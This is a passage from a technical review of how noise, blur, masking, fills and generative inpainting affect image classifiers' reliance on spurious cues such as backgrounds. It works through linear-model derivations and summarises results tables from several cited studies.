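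A model can average the noise away. If it gives the pixels a total weight of $a$, spread evenly, each pixel has weight $a/D$ and the noise in their sum has variance $D\,(a/D)^2\sigma^2 = a^2\sigma^2/D$. With weight $c$ on the bird, the expected loss on noisy images is

$$(1-a-c)^2 + \frac{c^2}{K} + \frac{a^2\sigma^2}{D}.$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $a\sigma^2/D = c/K$, so the tint's share of the total weight is

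$$\frac{a}{a+c} = \frac{D}{D+K\sigma^2}.$$

At unit noise this is $D/(D+K)$, which is Proposition 1 of Heo and colleagues. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, $D=1024$, and with $K=1$ the tint gets 99.9% of the weight. Cutting its share to 10% requires $\sigma^2 = 9216$, a noise standard deviation about 96 times as large as the cue. Their proof leaves out the loss on clean images. Including it with $\alpha=1$ halves the effect of the noise variance and raises the required $\sigma$ to about 136.

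Noise shaped like the cue works far better. If training adds the same random value to every masked pixel, in effect a random tint, the model can't average the noise away, and the cue's share becomes $1/(1+K\sigma^2)$. With $K=1$, noise only three times as large as the cue reduces that share to 10%.

Worst-case noise doesn't average out either, because it can push all the pixels in the same direction. In the linear model, it shifts the output by $\kappa a$ regardless of the number of pixels. Heo and colleagues present their example as a drawback of noise-based training in general, arguing that the worst noise becomes harder to find as the masked region grows. This concern is reasonable for deep networks, but the algebra applies only to independent random noise.

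They tested the methods on three tasks with known cues. In the first, half of each image shows a handwritten digit and the other half shows a colour patch that reveals the label in training but is misleading in the test images. The second task is to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones when the background reveals the answer. The third is to detect skin cancer in a collection where half of the harmless lesions have a coloured patch beside them. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group, with groups defined by the label in the first two tasks and by the label and the patch in the third.

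| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Worst-case noise | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Worst-case noise and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

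As the averaging argument predicts, random noise helped little on the digits, where every pixel in half the image repeats the cue. It helped more on the leaves, probably because the cues in their backgrounds are small and irregular, so even modest noise destroys them.

The gradients plausibly explain why combining the methods gave such a large gain on the digits. The gradient penalty made the gradient on the colour patch very small (a median of 0.0023), but it also shrank the gradient on the digit, so the patch still had about a quarter of the digit's influence. Interval bounds left a much larger gradient on the patch, 6.7, but this was only a twentieth of the gradient on the digit. In combination, the penalty could keep the patch's gradient small in absolute terms, while interval bounds could keep it small relative to the digit's.

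Compared with ordinary training, all the other methods recognised more of the harmless skin lesions that had no patch, but missed more cancers. They classified between 62% and 72% of the cancerous lesions correctly, compared with 79.6% for ordinary training.

Ghitu and colleagues ran the same three tasks with their own set-up. With interval bounds on the largest gradient, worst-group accuracy was 94.7% on the digits and 82.3% on the leaves, compared with 88.1% and 76.0% for the earlier combination of interval bounds and a gradient penalty. That combination scored 95.0% on the digits in the table above, so the gain there may depend on details of the set-up. Random sampling did best on the skin lesions, with 78.2%, but its average of 66.5% on the leaves is unreliable because results varied so much between runs. They also found that masks on a fifth of the training images were enough to suppress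 the cue effectively, which matters because people usually have to draw the masks.

### Noise over the whole image

Without a mask, noise affects both the object and the background, so what it protects against depends on the scale of the features. Any image is a sum of waves of different lengths. Long waves (low frequencies) make up broad areas of light and colour, and short waves (high frequencies) make up edges and fine texture.

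White noise, which is independent at each pixel, has the same strength at every frequency. Natural images do not, because their broad waves vary far more from picture to picture than their fine ones. Suppose a linear model uses waves that vary independently of one another, and wave $i$ has variance $s_i$ across the training images. Noise augmentation then multiplies the weight on that wave by

$$\frac{s_i}{s_i+\sigma^2}.$$

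A wave with 100 times the variance of the noise keeps 99% of its weight, and one with a hundredth of the noise's variance keeps 1%. Equal noise therefore mostly suppresses fine detail. If broad and fine features carry the same information, the model also shifts weight to the broad ones, just as weight shifted to the bird when an edit penalised the tint.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how sensitive deep networks are to each frequency. They added a single wave of fixed strength and random sign to each test image, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for every frequency. They plotted the error rates as a heat map with the lowest frequencies at the centre. For a linear model, each wave would change the output in proportion to the model's weight on that wave.

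On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network made many errors when noise was added at any but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise greatly reduced the errors from high-frequency noise, as did adversarial training, which uses worst-case noise over the whole image. But both methods more than doubled the error rate when the added noise contained only the lowest frequencies.

The same trade-off appears on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracies averaged over the five severity levels. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations that an algorithm selected for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair.

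| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 84.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

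Noise training raised the average accuracy over all corruptions, but it lowered accuracy by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast. Yin and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Ford and colleagues, in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. The table shows a smaller contrast loss from adversarial training because it averages over mild changes as well, and because the networks are different.

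A further test supports the frequency explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network without noise but put a filter in front of it to remove high frequencies. Accuracy rose to 87.7% on glass blur but fell to 81.9% on fog and 69.2% on contrast. Forcing the network to rely on broad features was enough to produce the same losses.

Noise training therefore offers little protection against the background in the gull example. The blue of the sea is a broad feature, and noise encourages the model to rely on it more. Broad features can also be useful without being recognisable. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, networks trained and tested on images reduced to blobs of colour still classified more than 30% of them correctly.

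Fog's low frequencies don't fully explain why it lowers accuracy. If they did, training on low-frequency noise should restore it. Yin and colleagues measured how strongly fog changes each wave on average and generated random noise with the same strengths. Training on this noise made the network more robust to low-frequency waves in the heat map, but accuracy on real fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the lowest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest.

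They suggest that a network can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies because those frequencies carry so much of the information in natural images. Another possible reason is that matching the strength of each wave matches only the diagonal of the penalty matrix. Fog changes many waves together, in a way that depends on the picture, because it fades dark areas more than light ones. Random noise lacks this structure.

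An edit that shares the structure does help. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, fine-tuned a network on images with altered contrast, which improved its accuracy on fog, frost and brightness changes without reducing it on clean images. On a hundred ImageNet classes, training on noise and blur instead gave a larger improvement on corruptions overall but raised the error on clean images from 11.8% to 13.2%.

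Saikia and colleagues then averaged the predictions of a network trained for high frequencies and one trained for low frequencies. The pair had an average error of 25.9% on corrupted images, compared with 29.0% for two networks that each trained on all the same noise, blur and contrast edits. Part of the difference came from an extra smoothing penalty on the high-frequency network. On the full ImageNet, a similar pair improved by only 0.7 points on drawings and other artistic renderings and by 1.5 points on objects in unusual poses and settings. Saikia and colleagues expected this, since noise, blur and contrast edits cannot imitate a change of pose.

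### What blur removes and what it leaves

Blur multiplies each wave $i$ in the image by a fixed fraction $b_i$, which is close to 1 for long waves and close to 0 for short ones. The penalty from the linear model, $(I-B)S(I-B)^\top$, then becomes $(1-b_i)^2 s_i$ for each wave, where $s_i$ is the wave's variance across the training images. Unlike noise, blur penalises a feature in proportion to this variance, but only if the blur removes the feature.

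A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels preserves a fraction $e^{-79/L^2}$ of the amplitude of a wave that is $L$ pixels long. For a 4-pixel wave, less than 1% remains, so the penalty is about 99% of $s_i$. For a 32-pixel wave, 93% remains and the penalty is about 0.5% of $s_i$. For a 200-pixel wave, which spans most of a typical input image, the penalty is about 0.0004% of $s_i$. Reducing the 200-pixel wave to a tenth of its amplitude would take a blur with a standard deviation of about 68 pixels, which would also make the bird unrecognisable.

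Blur is a sensible edit against cues such as film grain, compression artefacts, small print or the texture of waves. It preserves the overall colour of the scene, the position of the horizon and the rough layout of light and dark areas, so a model trained on blurred copies can still use these. Colour survives because blur averages the red, green and blue values separately.

The choice of perturbation matters even among blurs. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) took VGG-16, an image network trained on sharp photographs, and briefly trained it further on different blurs. The blurs imitated an out-of-focus lens, a subject moving in a straight line, and a camera shaking along an irregular path. The table shows how often the correct class was among the network's top five guesses.

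| Further training on | Sharp | Heavy defocus | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.9% | 61.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Sharp and mild defocus | 91.4% | 66.9% | 73.2% | 81.1% |
| Sharp and four strengths of defocus | 90.6% | 87.0% | 80.8% | 80.7% |
| Sharp and camera shake | 90.6% | 82.4% | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Heavy defocus only | 16.1% | 88.4% | 60.5% | 28.0% |

Most of this study's results show that robustness to one blur carries over to others, although later papers often cite it as evidence that it doesn't. Training on defocus improved accuracy on camera shake by up to 12 points, and training on camera shake improved accuracy on heavy defocus by 21. The exception was horizontal motion, where training on defocus slightly reduced accuracy. Defocus removes detail in all directions, whereas horizontal motion removes only detail that varies from left to right.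 A network that has learned to do without fine detail probably makes less use of the detail that horizontal motion preserves, which varies from top to bottom. Camera shake follows many paths, so training on it includes images blurred mainly in one direction.

The last row shows why it matters to keep the original images in the training set. A network trained only on heavily blurred images adapted to blur without becoming invariant to it. It recognised 88.4% of heavily blurred images but only 16.1% of sharp ones.

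Training on a mixture of sharp and blurred images did produce some invariance inside the network. Vasiljevic and colleagues compared which units were active on the sharp and blurred versions of an example image. The early layers still responded differently to the two versions, but the last layers before the classifier responded similarly. In the original network, the responses differed at every layer.

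### When robustness carries over

The best-known failure of transfer is between two types of noise that look alike to people. Uniform noise shifts each pixel by a random amount within a fixed range, and salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch on one distortion at a time and tested them on the others, using 16 categories such as dog, car and chair.

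Each network beat human observers on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on uniform noise, and one trained on uniform noise did nearly as badly on salt-and-pepper noise. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on eight conditions, leaving out one of the two noise types. Accuracy on the omitted noise was 11% to 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

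One plausible explanation is that each type of noise can be handled in a different way. A network can cope with salt-and-pepper noise by discarding pixels that are fully black or white and using the rest, which doesn't work when the noise changes every pixel's value. If so, the networks learned to undo a specific distortion, and their training didn't require a more general solution.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues got a much more favourable result in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. With $\sigma=0.5$, on pixel values between 0 and 1, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%. Some of that gain came from the noise corruptions in ImageNet-C, but accuracy on the other corruptions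 still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

Rusak and colleagues attribute the conflict to the strength of the noise. Very weak noise changes the images too little, and very strong noise leads the network to specialise in that noise. Geirhos and colleagues used extreme settings. Their salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of the pixels, and they reduced each picture's contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, which makes the same noise more than three times as large relative to the picture.

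The experiments also differ in other ways. Rusak and colleagues started with a network that already recognised clean images and kept clean images in every batch, which made it harder for the network to learn a solution that works only on noise. They also counted a gain of five points on blur, weather and digital corruptions as success, whereas Geirhos and colleagues compared their networks with ones trained on the same noise used in the test. Both sets of results are consistent with partial transfer.

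At moderate strength, the penalty matrix predicts when transfer will be complete. Independent Gaussian and uniform noise of the same variance have the same matrix, $\sigma^2 I$, so they penalize a linear model equally. Rusak and colleagues measured the median size of noise needed to make a network misclassify an image. For the original network, it was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise, and after training on Gaussian noise alone, it was 74.8 and 74.9.

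That agreement has limits in a deep network. Rusak and colleagues also trained a small generator to find the most damaging noise that is still independent at each pixel, and this noise made the original network misclassify images at a size of only 15.7. Training the classifier against a series of such generators raised accuracy on ImageNet-C without the noise corruptions to 47.7%, barely higher than training with well-chosen Gaussian noise did. When the generator could also produce patterns three pixels wide, accuracy on snow improved, probably because snowflakes cover small patches rather than single pixels.

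Training on corruptions similar to the test corruption helps a great deal. In an appendix, Yin and colleagues left out one CIFAR-10-C corruption at a time and trained on the rest at the same severity. The network trained without impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, reached 90.2% accuracy on it, compared with 54.3% for the ordinary network. Its training set still contained other types of noise, such as shot and speckle noise, at moderate strength. Accuracy on fog, which resembles fewer of the benchmark's other corruptions, rose by less than one percentage point.

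Evidence that scale improves robustness is mixed. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human robustness on 17 test sets. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested a range of widely used networks in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* and found that robustness did not reliably increase with the size of the model or its training set. Neither result isolates the effect of scale, because large models usually also differ from small ones in their training methods.

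### Different measures of size

Worst-case noise needs a limit, and which models count as robust depends on the limit chosen. The limit $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty \le \kappa$ allows every pixel to change by up to $\kappa$. The limit $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_1 \le \tau$ instead restricts the sum of the absolute changes, so the noise can concentrate on a few pixels. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the largest shift in output is $\kappa\sum_i\lvert w_i\rvert$ under the first limit and $\tau\max_i\lvert w_i\rvert$ under the second.

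Under these formulas, training against one kind of noise can select the model that is more sensitive to the other. Suppose one pixel carries the label at full strength, $\pm1$, and 100 others carry it at $\pm0.1$. A model could put a weight of 1 on the strong pixel, or a weight of 0.1 on each weak one, and output the label exactly either way. Noise on every pixel shifts the output of the strong-pixel model by $\kappa$ and that of the weak-pixel model by $10\kappa$, so training against it selects the strong-pixel model. Noise with a limited sum shifts the strong-pixel model by $\tau$ and the weak-pixel model by $0.1\tau$, so training against it selects the weak-pixel model.

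Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019 that, for a simple classification task, robustness to one type of perturbation can conflict with robustness to another. According to Rusak and colleagues' summary of that work, robustness to small changes in every pixel does not transfer to noise limited by the 1-norm or to rotations and shifts of the image, and the reverse also holds. Experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 supported the result.

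Training against worst-case noise, or adversarial training, can also reduce robustness to ordinary corruptions. Rusak and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, ten points less than the ordinary network, with especially large losses on fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training raised the average score on CIFAR-10-C by almost four points. Robustness to worst-case noise therefore doesn't reliably predict robustness in general, and whether adversarial training helps or hurts can depend on the dataset.

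When training with random noise, combining several norms matters more than which norm is used. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with random noise limited in size by various norms. An ordinary network had an average error of 46.2% on corruptions other than noise. Training with a single norm gave errors between 44.2% and 47.0%, and for most norms, stronger noise increased the error. A mixture of three norms, including one that limits only the number of changed pixels, reduced the error to 41.8% but raised the error on clean images from 23.2% to 26.0%.

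## Covering and inpainting a region

Noise and blur leave some of the original content in place. An engineer can instead delete a masked region completely, but every pixel needs a value, so something has to fill the space. The fill determines how much of the cue survives and what new pattern appears in the model's input.

### Six fills

If the mask covers the sea behind a gull, filling it with constant grey removes the sea's colour, texture and layout, and keeps only the outline of the mask. It also introduces a flat area with sharp edges, which rarely appears in photographs.

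The effect of filling a region with a mean colour depends on which pixels are averaged. The mean over the whole dataset is another constant, the same for every image. Filling a sea background with its own mean colour removes the waves and the horizon but leaves the region blue, so a model can still use the tint.

Filling the region with random values removes everything about the sea and introduces coloured static. Because the static differs from copy to copy, the model can't associate it with one colour. Some of the random colours resemble a forest's, so a few copies show waterbirds against the colours of a landbird's background.

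Shuffling moves the background pixels to random positions. This removes all spatial structure, such as the horizon and the waves, but keeps every pixel's colour, so a sea becomes blue noise and a forest becomes green noise.

Tiling fills a masked region by copying from the rest of the image, while inpainting infers the content from it. If the mask covers the gull, tiling replaces the bird with repeated rectangles of sea. This keeps real water from the image but introduces repetition and seams. Generative inpainting also replaces the bird with water, but any new pattern it introduces is much harder to see.

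### The same masks with different fills

Chang and colleagues compared most of these fills on the same images and masks. They altered the background to make label-preserving examples and removed the object to make label-changing ones, then trained with each kind separately and with both together. For images without an object, they tried penalising the old label and also tried pushing the model towards equal probabilities for all classes, but the equal-probability target did little to remove the spurious cue.

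Random fills combined a broad random colour with fine noise. Inpainting used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Another method added adversarial noise to the background, shifting each pixel there by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss.

The table shows accuracy on Mixed-Next, where the background always points to the same wrong class, and on Waterbirds test images with mismatched backgrounds. The network was a variant of ResNet-50, and each figure is an average of three runs.

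| Training examples added | Mixed-Next | Waterbirds, mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 76.1% |
| Background random | 53.0% | 80.7% |
| Background shuffled | 53.3% | 79.6% |
| Background with adversarial noise | 47.9% | 69.3% |
| Object replaced with grey | 48.8% | 81.9% |
| Object replaced with random values | 49.3% | 73.2% |
| Object replaced with its shuffled pixels | 48.4% | 71.7% |
| Object replaced with tiles | 45.9% | 81.6% |
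| Object inpainted | 50.0% | 85.6% |
| Object inpainted, background random or shuffled | 54.2% | 89.6% |

Of the perturbations used alone, altering the background worked best on Mixed-Next, and removing the object by inpainting worked best on Waterbirds. Combining the two kinds of example worked better than either one alone on both datasets.

A network can score higher on Mixed-Next without learning to ignore the background. Training on shuffled backgrounds raised accuracy on all four ImageNet-9 test sets, including the original photographs, where the background is helpful. Chang and colleagues therefore measured reliance on the background more directly, by recording how much the probability of the next class rose when that class's background replaced the original. The rise was 10.1 percentage points for the ordinary model, 9.2 after training on shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 after training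 on inpainted objects. Shuffling probably helped mostly by showing the network more varied pictures of each object, which made it better at recognising objects in general.

Inpainting reduced the model's reliance on the background more, and the model lost some of the accuracy the background had provided. Its accuracy on Waterbirds images with matching backgrounds fell from 98.4% to 95.2%.

Results on wildlife camera photographs were much less clear. The score was the area under the curve, a measure of ranking where 50 is chance. At new camera locations, the ordinary model scored 70.2 and every single fill scored between 68.9 and 70.9, with variation between runs of up to 2.8 points. Adversarial noise, the worst choice on Waterbirds, scored 71.9. The best result, 74.0, came from tiling over the animal and penalising the model's gradient on the background. The inpainter had not trained on images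 from these cameras, which may be why it didn't help.

Roder and Schweighofer repeated the Waterbirds test with the combined method. Worst-group accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training. When they removed every bird on a mismatched background from the training set, the combined method reached 79.1% and ordinary training 33.4%. Methods that give more weight to rare groups could not help in that second test, because the training set had no examples of those groups, but fills can break the link between bird and background without them.

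### Looking at the object is not enough

Saliency maps offer a check on these methods by scoring how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. If training has made the model ignore the background, the high scores should fall on the object. Chang and colleagues measured the overlap between the high scores and the object for all their models and compared it with accuracy.

Overlap was only weakly related to accuracy, accounting for 40% of its variation on Mixed-Next ($R^2 = 0.4$) and 8% on mismatched Waterbirds images. Two ImageNet-9 models had the same overlap score of 61.2, but the one trained with a strong penalty on background gradients was 45.9% accurate on Mixed-Next, while the one trained with both kinds of fill and a mild gradient penalty was 55.5% accurate. On Waterbirds, the model with the highest overlap was less accurate on mismatched images than the ordinary model.

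One reason, suggested by the gradient results from the previous section, may be that training can make a saliency map look right for each image while the prediction still changes when the whole background does. A saliency map also can't show whether the model uses the right features of the bird.

### The outline of the mask

A fill that replaces every pixel of an object can still reveal what the object was. For example, filling a gull's exact outline with flat grey leaves a gull-shaped patch.

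Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much a mask alone can reveal about an image's class. They trained a new network on black-and-white masks marking the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's predictions on CIFAR-10. Without any image content, the network identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network that was given the full images. The masks were based on a classifier's predictions rather than hand-drawn outlines, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to gull-shaped holes. But it shows that a mask's shape alone can carry most of the information about a class.

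Whether this information leaks into the filled image depends on the fill. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the filled image, and let $I(A;B)$ be the mutual information, the amount that knowing $A$ reveals about $B$. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the information about the class that the remaining pixels provide once the mask is known, and the second is the information the mask provides by itself. The last term is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the filled image. If the fill is a constant, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the last term is zero and the model has access to all the information the mask provides about the class. Rong and colleagues confirmed that a three-layer network could identify constant-filled pixels with almost no errors.

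Their alternative sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Some neighbours are missing too, so the pixel values come from solving a system of linear equations. A little random noise is then added to hide the smoothness of the result. The small network was much worse at detecting these pixels, but the fill didn't remove the problem completely. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that merely smoothing or thickening the importance maps used to make the masks still changed the results in most comparisons.

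In training examples where the fill replaces the background, the outline is the bird's own, and the model should use it. But when the fill replaces the bird, it can leave a gull-shaped hole labelled "not a waterbird", which trains the model to discount a gull's shape as evidence of a waterbird. On ImageNet-9, Chang and colleagues therefore used rectangular boxes to remove objects. A box hides the outline, but its size and proportions still reveal something about the object, and it also removes some of the background that the example was meant to keep.

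### The fill as a new cue

Ordinary image networks react strongly to fills they have not seen in training. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded the predictions of a ResNet-50. As they masked more patches, the predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", whatever the picture showed. This happened even when they masked the least important patches first. With a quarter of the image masked, the predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones.

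Filling the patches with the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image or a random colour per pixel gave similar results to filling them with black, so the bias was not specific to black. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but a person could still roughly make out the class of a fully blurred image.

This affects training as well as testing. A consistency loss on grey-filled copies penalises any change in the model's output, including a change towards "crossword puzzle" that has nothing to do with the background. In the linear model, this effect was the extra penalty for a fill that differs from the average background. Part of the training therefore makes the model insensitive to grey squares, which is useful if the deployed model receives images with grey squares but is otherwise mostly wasted.

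Jain and colleagues found two remedies. One was to retrain the ResNet with half of the patches blacked out, which made its predictions much more stable. The other was to use a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of separate patches and can therefore leave the masked patches out of its input instead of filling them.

Simply using a transformer doesn't solve the problem if black pixels still go into it. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned one to detect tumours in brain scans. Blacking out irrelevant patches changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. They measured the bias as

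$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{class frequencies on masked images} \,\big\|\, \text{class frequencies on clean images}\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two sets of frequencies are equal and grows as they diverge. If a model answers "tumor" for 50% of clean scans and 10% of masked ones, for example, the bias is $0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} \approx 0.37$. The measure misses errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of changes in each direction.

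Sridhar and colleagues reduced the bias by fitting a linear correction to the model's output scores, without retraining the model. The correction makes masked images a fairer test of the model, but it doesn't train the model to ignore anything.

The problem is more serious when the fill predicts the label. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, studied a model that detects tennis rackets in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. The model found 86.6% of the rackets in images with people and 41.2% in images without. When they covered the people in images that contained both a person and a racket, the model's prediction changed 63% of the time.

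If those covered images are added to the training set, labelled "racket", every image with a grey box contains a racket, and the model can learn to rely on the box instead of the person. Their method, SPIRE, avoids this by choosing the edits so that the fill doesn't predict whether an image contains a racket. Suppose a training set has 90 images with a racket and a person, 10 with only a racket, 10 with only a person and 90 with neither. SPIRE makes 80 copies of images with both, covering the person in 40 and the racket in the other 40. It also makes 80 copies of images with neither, pasting a racket into 40 and a person into the other 40. Every combination now has 90 images, so people no longer predict rackets. Half of the grey boxes appear in images with a racket, and so do half of the pasted objects.

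On the full COCO dataset, Plumb and colleagues applied the method to 29 such pairs of objects. The gap in false detections between images with and without the misleading object shrank by 28%, and the gap in missed detections shrank by 14%. Accuracy on the original data fell slightly.

This balancing isn't always possible. In one experiment, the task was to tell runways from streets, and the misleading object was an aeroplane. Deleting an aeroplane doesn't turn a runway into a street, so Plumb and colleagues could only cover existing planes with grey boxes and paste planes into images that had none. The boxes then predicted "runway" as well as the planes had. Even so, on natural photographs weighted so that planes no longer predicted the answer, average precision (a ranking score out of 100) rose from 48.9 to 83.2. A model can learn a new shortcut from a fill that predicts the label, but it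 won't necessarily do so.

Tiling in Chang and colleagues' experiment seems to be a case where it did. Tiling over objects left accuracy on the original ImageNet-9 photographs almost unchanged, at 81.9%, but reduced it from 71.0% to 58.8% on Mixed-Same. The mixed test images also have tiles in their backgrounds. In training, tiles appeared only in pictures whose background suggested a class that the model was supposed to reject. A model that learned this rule would reject the right answer on Mixed-Same, where the tiled background matches the object. Accuracy fell less on Mixed-Rand (5.0 points) and least on Mixed-Next (1.6 points), where the background suggests a wrong class anyway. On Waterbirds, which has no tiles in its test images, tiling raised accuracy on mismatched birds.

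Testing a model on the same fill used in training is misleading, because the model can learn to handle that fill without learning to ignore the cue. Plumb and colleagues left such tests out of their comparisons and measured accuracy only on natural images.

### How an inpainter restores the cue

Inpainting avoids obvious holes, but in the linear model even a perfect inpainter penalised only the variation that the surroundings leave undetermined.

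Suppose the visible part of a photograph makes water 95% likely in the masked part, with land the only alternative. Comparing the original content with a perfect inpainter's fill, one is water and the other land in only $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$ of cases. A random swap between equally common land and water scenes would change the background in 50% of cases. So the more reliably the surroundings predict the cue, the less the edit teaches the model to ignore it.

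Masking the whole background doesn't necessarily help, because the inpainter still uses the bird as context for filling it in. Ordinary photographs include many gulls over the sea, so an inpainter trained on them may well paint the sea again when only the gull is left. The edit then reproduces the correlation it was supposed to break.

A written instruction such as "a forest" can steer the generator away from what it would produce by default. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tested an automated version of this approach with diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. A language model suggested background changes, an inpainter made them, and a vision-language model accepted or rejected the results. The accepted edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of them changed the true background from one type to the other.

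The table compares worst-group accuracy after training on these edits with accuracy after training on exact edits, which use the benchmark's own backgrounds and objects. UrbanCars is a set of car images with two misleading cues, the background and a second object. The second row is for a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark.

| Test set | Ordinary | Generated edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
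| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% |

Alavi concludes that the editor was the bottleneck, since the same procedure for finding cues worked well with exact edits. The experiment doesn't establish why the edits failed. Possible reasons include agreement with the surroundings, poor masks, and ignored instructions.

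The linear example shows roughly how much a low success rate matters. A tint that flips in a fraction $q$ of the edits has a penalty of $4q$. With $\lambda = 1$, accuracy on images with the wrong tint would be 22% if the tint flipped in 14% of edits and 66% if it flipped in 43%. A stronger consistency loss can compensate, because the few successful edits still penalise the right direction. Plain augmentation has no such setting. If the background matches the label in every original and flips in 14% of the edited copies, it still matches in the other 86% and remains a good cue.

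Inpainters can also restore an object they were supposed to remove. *CrimEdit* (2025) notes that ordinary diffusion inpainters often put unwanted objects inside the mask, and that prompts such as "empty" or "background" often fail to prevent this. If the new object is another gull, a label-changing example becomes a picture of a waterbird labelled "not a waterbird". Even a clean removal can leave evidence of the object outside the mask. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) handles shadows, reflections and taillight glare with a remover that edits beyond the mask, and discards scenes where the object is still identifiable.

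### When realism helps

A realistic fill is most useful for removing an object while keeping its background. The surroundings should determine the new content, because the model needs training images of an empty sea. Realism also matters because, if the hole is obvious, the model can learn to reject the old label whenever it detects a hole and still rely on the sea in ordinary photographs. This would explain why inpainting was the best way to remove objects on Waterbirds, and why filling the hole with random or shuffled values left the model less accurate than ordinary training. Grey boxes fit this explanation less well, since they are just as easy to detect but still improved accuracy on average, although the results varied a lot between runs.

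Realistic fills are not always much better than simple ones. Plumb and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer for a pair of objects, bottles and people, and got balanced accuracies of 70.4% with grey boxes and 70.2% with inpainting. Balancing had already made the grey boxes useless as a cue, so a realistic fill had less to improve. Roder and Schweighofer likewise found that a generative fill beat simple ones by only about two points when used to fill the holes left by cutting birds out of backgrounds.

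Realistic inpainting can fail to reduce a model's reliance on a spurious background. The edit has to contradict the correlation, and the most plausible background for a gull is the one the model should stop using. Shuffled and random backgrounds are unrealistic, yet both improved accuracy on mismatched images. Chang and colleagues did not inpaint the backgrounds, so their experiment doesn't directly compare inpainting with shuffled or random backgrounds.

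Diffusion models also leave traces that people rarely notice. *PixPerfect* (2025) lists colour shifts, smoothed detail, mismatched noise, visible seams and the absence of the compression artefacts found in the rest of the picture. Some of these traces extend outside the mask because, according to *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026), many diffusion editors compress the whole image into an internal representation and then rebuild it, which can alter pixels anywhere in the image. A network can learn to detect such traces, so a fill that looks perfect to a person may still show the network which region was edited, as a grey box would.

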